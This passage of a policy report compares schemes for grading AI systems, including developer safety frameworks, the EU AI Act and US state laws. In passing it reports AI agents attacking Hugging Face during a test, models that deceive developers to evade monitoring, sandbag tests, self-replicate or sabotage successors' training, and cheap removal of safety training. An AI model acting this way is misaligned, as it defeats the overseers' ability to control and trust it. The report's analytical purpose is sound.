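The agent is therefore strong on all three counts, which puts it in Tier 3, the tier the Future of Life Institute labels AGI. Nobody could use it until its developer had formally proved that it was controllable. Either the scheme would ban an ordinary commercial product, or "strong" has to mean something stricter than the institute's own examples suggest. A regulator who wanted to allow coding agents could put them in Tier 2 by treating the programmer's review at the end as significant oversight. Whether the product was registered or banned would then depend on how the regulator interpreted "significant".

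Classifying systems this way also creates a timing problem. A company could register a chatbot model as Tier 2, train it, and only then connect it to tools and let it act alone. The finished agent would belong in Tier 3, but it would be too late to approve its training plan. Aguirre's wording prevents this by counting the model as autonomous from the start. However, he also says it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that can't easily be made autonomous. If he is right, most expert chatbots would join the coding agents in Tier 3, leaving mainly narrow systems in Tier 2.

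The count also gives some odd results. The free chess program Stockfish plays better than any human, so it is strong in intelligence and would need a government safety audit. The institute rates MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several games, as both general and intelligent. This puts it in Tier 2 with o3, although a program that plays Go and video games can do far less harm. Aguirre recognises that the count can also rate a system too low. He thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier than the count would give it, because it could be dangerous even if it were narrow and passive.

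*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) avoids some vagueness by setting numerical conditions for each of its levels. To count as an "agentic" language model, for example, a system must score at least 0.5 for autonomy on bounded tasks and use at least three tools, with a success rate of at least 60% when conditions change slightly. Two inspectors who ran the same tests would get the same answer, but someone would still have to choose the tests and justify the thresholds.

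### Phases set by the balance of power

*Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for non-technical policymakers, comes closest to grading systems by strategic power. It uses "AGI" unusually broadly, for everything from a chatbot to a system that could defeat humanity.

In the below-human phase, systems can do many things but tend to do them worse than people. The essay places the chatbots of its time here, and the main concerns are bias, false information, and help with fraud or weapons. Human-level systems can do a wide range of the valuable work that people do. This could lead to job losses, dependence on AI, and a company or government doubling its effective workforce within weeks. Some of these systems might also automate AI research, which would bring on the next phase quickly. Moderately superhuman systems regularly do things that no human could, and people might lose control of them. In the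 superintelligent phase, humanity would lose any struggle with AI.

This last boundary is explicitly about power, while the earlier ones compare a system's skills with those of individual people. Humanity would win against below-human systems and probably against human-level ones, but the outcome against moderately superhuman systems would be a toss-up. Below-human systems roughly match the low-power tier and human-level ones the intermediate tier. The moderately superhuman phase spans the intermediate and high-power tiers because it includes systems that might or might not beat humanity as a whole.

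The essay attaches no legal duties to its phases, but its policy advice differs by phase. It suggests that it may be too late to design ideal rules from scratch for below-human and human-level systems, and that governments should prepare for moderately superhuman ones instead. It advises developers to keep building and deploying useful human-level systems but to stop short of a level it calls "g(doom)", above which deploying a misaligned system would probably be disastrous for humanity. Better methods of control would raise that level over time, and developers could go past it once they had made considerable progress on alignment.

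A threshold that rises as safety improves makes more sense than a fixed one, since the danger depends partly on people's defences, but it's much harder to locate. *Four Phases of AGI* lists several problems that people would have to solve first, including how to measure general intelligence beyond the human range and how to predict a model's abilities before training it. Without those methods, a developer could pass g(doom) and find out only afterwards.

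The advice also depends on how long each phase lasts. The essay suggests that the moderately superhuman phase could run from 2028 to 2035 if investment continues and no other obstacles arise. One reader expected it to last between one and eight months, because a large population of human-level AI researchers might find better algorithms very quickly. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. If a law proposed at the start of the phase took as long, it could arrive halfway through the phase by the essay's estimate, but well after its end by the reader's.

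Another reader objected to the term "human-level", saying it was useful when AI was far from human ability but is too vague now that AI is close. This reader would divide it into skills such as memory, planning and learning. In reply, someone proposed keeping the phases but defining them only by a system's power to change the world, whatever skills it uses. This is nearly the definition of strategic power, and the person who proposed it admitted that nobody has particularly good measures of it.

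### Performance and autonomy on separate scales

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", proposes separate scales for performance and autonomy. The main scale, performance, runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 and applies separately to narrow and general systems. A Level 1 ("emerging") system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively. A Level 5 system outperforms every human.

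These levels are more demanding than they sound because they compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. A system at the 50th percentile of programmers would already program better than the great majority of people. A general system also has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks, so a few exceptional results don't raise its rating. In 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated it as emerging AGI. They put AlphaFold at Level 5 among narrow systems.

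Autonomy runs from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5, where the AI is a fully autonomous agent. At Levels 1 to 4, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, in that order. The coding agent shows why it helps to separate the scales. If a programmer asks a model for a few lines of code, the model is a consultant, at Level 2. If the same model plans and carries out the repair while the programmer gives feedback, it is closer to an expert, at Level 4. Its performance rating stays the same because Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do rather than how people have deployed it.

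A regulator could therefore set one rule for the developer, based on performance, and another for whoever chooses the level of autonomy. The Future of Life Institute's count combines performance and autonomy, so a company can lower a system's tier by restricting its autonomy. This rewards caution, but the lower tier hides how capable the system would be without the restriction.

Morris and colleagues link their levels to risks but not to legal duties. Below Level 3, they expect harm from general systems to come mostly from people who misuse them. At Level 3, they expect economic disruption as AI replaces workers in more industries. They think extreme risks, such as deception by misaligned systems, become most likely at Levels 4 and 5.

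Jack Clark suggested in his newsletter Import AI (2023) that policy makers who needed a definition of AGI could point to these levels, since human performance is measurable. But Morris and colleagues don't provide a test. They leave open which tasks a test should include, whether the humans in the comparison may use AI tools, and what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

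The split between narrow and general is also crude. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces it with five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an AI agent has mastered and how varied they are. The Future of Life Institute's scheme is crude in the same way, since a system either has strong generality or doesn't. A finer scale could separate MuZero from o3.

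### Tiers for users

The newest of these proposals, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would base access to an AI system on the system's capability. Tier 1 systems are for learning and have deliberately limited abilities. Anyone could use them, and their developers could publish the weights. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, and users would face more checks on their identity and activity as capability rises. Tier 3 systems are at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, through an interface that records each organisation's activity and lets the provider cut off its access.

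An evaluator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, autonomy, domain, and usage and safety record, and the highest rating would set the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage/safety)

Suppose an evaluator rates the coding agent 2 for capability, because it is below the frontier, and 1 for domain, because it works on ordinary software. It runs for long periods with authority to act, which points to a 3 for autonomy, and its developer offers it for autonomous operation, which means at least a 3 for usage. The highest rating sets the tier, so the agent is in tier 3 and a student couldn't use it at home. Calling it an educational product wouldn't change this, because a declared purpose can only raise a tier.

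Taking the highest rating works better than counting for the virology system, because its dangerous domain is enough to raise its tier. But a simple program that answered a shop's emails for weeks without supervision could end up in Tier 3 for its autonomy alone, even though it could do very little damage.

Toh and Jain, who wrote the proposal, oppose publishing the weights of Tier 3 systems because a safety test of the original model reveals little about modified versions. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computation. They acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish them anyway. A rule about access would come too late for a model like V4-Pro, whose weights are already public.

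### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it measures | Compared with which humans | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's categories | Breadth and general proficiency | The brightest individuals | A federal authority, with independent auditors | Audits and licences; no licence for uncontrollable systems |
| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Autonomy, generality, intelligence and computation | Experts in the relevant tasks | National authorities | Audits, limits on risk, formal proof or a ban |
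| Aguirre's version | The same, including autonomy that is easy to add | Experts in the relevant tasks | National authorities, and courts for liability | Safety cases, strict liability or a ban |
| *Four Phases of AGI* | General capability, then the balance of power | Individuals, then all of humanity | Nobody named | No fixed duties; a moving limit on what to build |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Performance and generality, with autonomy separate | Adults who have the relevant skill | Nobody named | No duties |
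| *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* | Capability, autonomy, domain, and usage and safety | None | Independent evaluation bodies | Limits on who may use the system |

Most of these schemes compare AI with individuals, so they are poor guides to strategic power. A system that outperforms every individual might still be less powerful than a government. Only the last boundary in *Four Phases of AGI* accounts for this, and nobody knows how to test for it. Even comparisons with individuals are unreliable. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, points out that people differ enormously at any given task and that AI will be far ahead of them in some abilities and well behind in others. For this reason, Aguirre prefers to define AGI by its three properties, but his test for intelligence still relies on "human expert-level performance".

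Who decides matters more when the criteria are vague. Under the Future of Life Institute's scheme, authorities in every country where people can use a system would have to approve it, so one country could find the coding agent's human oversight significant while its neighbour banned the same product. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements. Developers can classify their own systems quickly, but nobody checks the result. Legislators can set thresholds with authority, but the process tends to be slow and the thresholds coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, which would publish the criteria and the evidence each tier requires.

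The Future of Life Institute's scheme and Aguirre's version of it have the most complete duties, while Morris and colleagues offer the better structure for measurement. A regulator could combine them by replacing "strong intelligence" with a percentile of skilled adults and moving autonomy into a separate rule for deployment. The coding agent's developer would then be responsible for how capable the model is, and the company using the agent would be responsible for how much it lets the agent do alone. The regulator would still need an agreed set of tasks, a pass mark, and a separate rule for dangerous specialities such as virology.

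## How do AI developers sort their own models?

The leading AI developers already grade their own models on scales they designed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Each capability has its own thresholds, so a model is rated separately on each capability instead of being placed in a single tier. The companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, though some laws now require large developers to publish one.

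### Separate levels for biology, hacking and AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2, which concerns inventing weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists who could help them develop something as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model that explains known methods very clearly might cross CB-1 but stay below CB-2 because it adds nothing for an expert.

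At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It filters dangerous requests automatically, with exemptions for vetted users, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways of getting round the filters), and guards the model's weights against theft. At CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong for a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more at CB-2 than Anthropic itself promises, by making models secure even against well-funded attackers.

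OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI puts less well understood dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests, in a separate research category (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

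The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". It covers similar risks and adds a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google tests models for early signs that they are approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before release and tightens security against theft of the model.

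| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: helps people with basic training. CB-2: replaces rare experts in developing new weapons | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones | Helps people with low or medium resources cause severe harm |
| Hacking | No threshold | High: removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe harm |
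| AI research | Could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: automates AI research fully | Speeds up AI progress substantially; at a higher level, could replace any AI research team at Google |

If Anthropic built a model that was superb at hacking and ordinary at everything else, OpenAI's framework would put it in the top level, but Anthropic's own policy has no hacking level for it. Anthropic could still take precautions, but it hasn't said in advance which hacking result would require them.

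### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach its High level for hacking ability, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

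In February 2026, OpenAI rated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in hacking for the first time. It did so as a precaution, without definite proof that the model had reached that level. The public could still use the model, but OpenAI monitored requests for signs of attacks and let security professionals get fuller access by proving who they were.

On 7 August, OpenAI likewise announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI then gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

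OpenAI made the larger change inside the company. In July, its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, which showed that restricting customers was not enough. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) argues that building and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet a stricter security standard, isolated workloads from the network and tested its defences continuously. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also describes a new monitoring system, in which classifiers flag suspicious activity and automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and use of tools. OpenAI designed it to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

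Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, of these safeguards, the monitoring alone added about 20% to the computation required. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run.

The company also started rewriting the framework in August. Critical is the highest level in the existing version, so a later model that was far better at hacking than Astra would get the same label. The company would have to decide what additional safeguards the new model needed, with no higher threshold to trigger that decision.

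### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also change what a level requires if the required safeguards are expensive. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

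Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, so it now recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model is safe, without specifying how they should make it safe.

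Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as necessary until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

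That leaves out a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. If every developer adopted the same conditions, two careless companies that were equally far along could each cite the other as a reason to continue.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewrite among his complaints about Anthropic's conduct because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very aggressively. thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but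 a record of good choices can't fully replace a pledge, which outsiders can rely on before they know what the company will choose.

### A threshold that no single model crossed

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, as long as AI plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

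Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computation grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold gain in one year and an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in two. A company moving at double speed would make that 81-fold gain in one year.

This has proved hard to measure, and Anthropic revised the definition in both April and July. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than 2-fold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned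 towards thinking they hadn't.

METR also estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval includes 2, so we can't tell from this estimate whether the company was above or below that threshold.

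On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the filing was about the company's research as a whole, while the earlier assessment was about one model.

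Acting on a forecast makes sense here, since benchmarks only reveal faster research after it has happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions prevented METR from sharing some of the forecasts it had seen.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity, use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically and pursue ambitious security research. It also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had achieved this for biological weapons filters by October.

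On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models could help with research on their successors. The policy sets neither period, and Amodei described the training delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger. He called the delays costly, although *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its promise to do so, but without that promise, the timing and length were up to the company.

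### The case for grading by expected harm

Caputo and colleagues would rather base the levels on expected harm than on capability, where possible. They accept that capability tests are relatively simple to run, but a test result is only a lower limit on what a model can do, and it doesn't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. Astra, for example, keeps its Critical rating whether or not its public version refuses hacking requests, but its expected harm should fall if the refusals work.

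Hacking is one of the areas where they think this could work soonest. Security experts have decades of data on attacks, and organisations already report many incidents. Attacks should also succeed against weakly defended systems before well-defended ones, which would give regulators some warning. Loss of control is much harder, because the possible outcomes vary so widely that nobody can reliably estimate the severity.

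Numerical estimates would also let a developer work out how many safeguards it needs to keep risk below a set limit. Caputo and colleagues give an invented example of a safeguard that costs $500,000 and makes it 10% less likely that someone extracts dangerous help from a model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, which they treat as unacceptable, and the developer has to reduce this to 1%. If each such safeguard cut the remaining risk by 10%, the developer would need 16, at a cost of $8 million. One jailbreak might defeat several safeguards at once, so the cost could be much higher. If attackers can remove any safeguard, Caputo and colleagues think a sufficiently capable model may have to stay unreleased.

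A model's tier would also change over its lifetime. The developer would forecast the tier before training, check it during and after training, and reassess it after release if someone found a new jailbreak or a dangerous new group appeared. Companies know little about such groups, so Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments provide that part of the estimate.

Estimated harm seems a better target than capability alone, but a company that wanted to release a model could easily lower its estimate of how many people would misuse it, and outsiders would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. With a capability test, they can at least try to reproduce the result. It therefore makes sense to keep capability thresholds as a minimum and use estimates of harm to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

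### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria and recorded quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

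| Area | Best practice across all companies | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is biggest in governance, and companies could close much of it without scientific advances. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. By contrast, even the best practice scored poorly on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

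The thresholds were vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry. This is a fair concern about the conditions Anthropic adopted a few months later.

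The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good habits and a short document would do badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. The criteria come from a risk management scheme by some of the same people who did the study, including Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, who also helped write the Oxford memo. The study and the memo both recommend that companies state their tolerance for risk as a probability and a severity, but because of this overlap, their agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings. The findings about missing auditors and vague wording are more persuasive because anyone can check them against the documents.

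### How close the levels come to strategic power

Hacking and research can both bring power, so the frameworks cover part of what makes a system strategically strong. The AI research thresholds also compare a model with an organised group of people, since Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its whole research staff. But those researchers aren't trying to stop the model, so a system could match them at designing experiments and still lose a contest with a competent government.

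Developers pay less attention to skills such as persuasion and coalition building. Google DeepMind has a level for manipulation, and OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. None of the thresholds in the table above depends on how much money a system controls or how many copies of it are running.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. Such a system might manipulate how its successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence of their safety. The threshold depends on how a system is used and what it can access, as well as on its abilities, so the same model could cross it inside an AI company but not on a customer's laptop.

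The sabotage threshold is still a single cutoff rather than a scale. A system crosses it if its sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe more likely, and a system much weaker than the people around it could do that. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas, and an AI chief executive that outmanoeuvred every rival firm wouldn't reach High in any of them if it was mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research.

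## How do existing laws sort AI models?

Existing laws sort AI models by what people use them for, by how much computation their training took and, in three American states, partly by how much money the developer earns. These laws leave finer grading by capability to companies, but have started to hold companies to the levels those companies choose.

### The European Union's two systems

The AI Act's older system sorts AI into four classes by use. The provider of a high-risk tool, such as one that ranks job applicants, must manage its risks, keep logs, and design it so that a person can override its output or stop it. The stop requirement is a rule about control, but it applies based on the system's use, regardless of how capable the system is. A mediocre model that marks school exams needs a stop button, while a far more capable one that edits advertising copy doesn't.

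The newer system applies to general-purpose models, whatever people do with them. It puts a model in the top class, models with systemic risk, if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after considering its benchmark results, autonomy, available tools and number of users. DeepSeek's V4-Pro could therefore be placed in the top class even if its training took only 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its open weights wouldn't exempt it, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

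The Act contains little detail on how to assess systemic risk. The details are in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Signatories of the Code must write a safety framework that defines "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, although a provider can add other measures, such as the model's propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Astra is already at the top level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the framework would fail that condition for hacking if it were the company's only scale. The Code doesn't set the tiers, so two providers can choose different thresholds.

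Every signatory has to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. Providers should also consider which tools and computing resources the model can reach, and how easily it can run at scale. These factors contribute to strategic power, but the Code doesn't combine them into a measure or compare the model with any group of people.

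The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it can't fine a company merely for declining to sign the Code. The rules for high-risk uses start later, and national authorities will enforce most of them.

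### Three American states with one template

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), but three states have passed their own AI laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

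Under that template, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53 sets duties according to the developer's size (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

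| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Compute trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue trigger for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main addition to the template | Yearly official review of the definitions | Registration, and a share of the regulator's costs | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

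New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computation to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A 2026 amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue figure. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

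A revenue threshold exempts small companies, but also well-funded companies that don't sell anything yet. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a safety framework. It also wouldn't face California's or New York's civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents, which apply only to large frontier developers.

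California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it would be 0.01% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company $300 million.

### What the states leave to the developers

None of the three laws defines a dangerous capability level. Each requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A developer can then face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, although the company still chooses what to promise. It can also change the framework without anyone's permission, even to drop a promise to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since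 a vague framework is harder to break.

Illinois' audits would help with enforcement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, can read unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. An auditor could therefore find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but wouldn't have to say whether the test was any good.

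The laws are meant to prevent catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

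Loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring is also reportable, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Under this definition, an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face might not be reportable if nobody was hurt and the agents hadn't deceived OpenAI. An escape that did little damage would still be a useful early warning for a regulator worried about control.

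### Enforcement and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York has prepared more visibly than the other states for its law to take effect. It has opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is less demanding than a licence, because the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and developers don't have to prove in it that a model is safe. On 17 November, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three state laws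 together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting.

Congress could still override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those three areas cover most of what the state laws require. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, but she hasn't released the full text. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and it was still unclear what they would do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

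The White House has opposed state laws of this kind. Utah's HB 286, which had the same two triggers and a Republican sponsor, passed a House committee without dissent. The administration then called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### One model under two thresholds

A worked example shows how differently the EU and the states can treat the same model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens of text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives the usual factor of six:

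6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but 36% of the American one. In Europe, the developer would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. In California, New York and Illinois, the template would not cover the model even if the developer earned $50 billion a year.

The estimate leaves out the later stages of training, but including them probably wouldn't change the result. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that these stages take 10 to 20% of training computation. At 20%, the total would be 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To cross the American line, the developer would have to use another 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the main run, or 64% of the new total. Alternatively, it could train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

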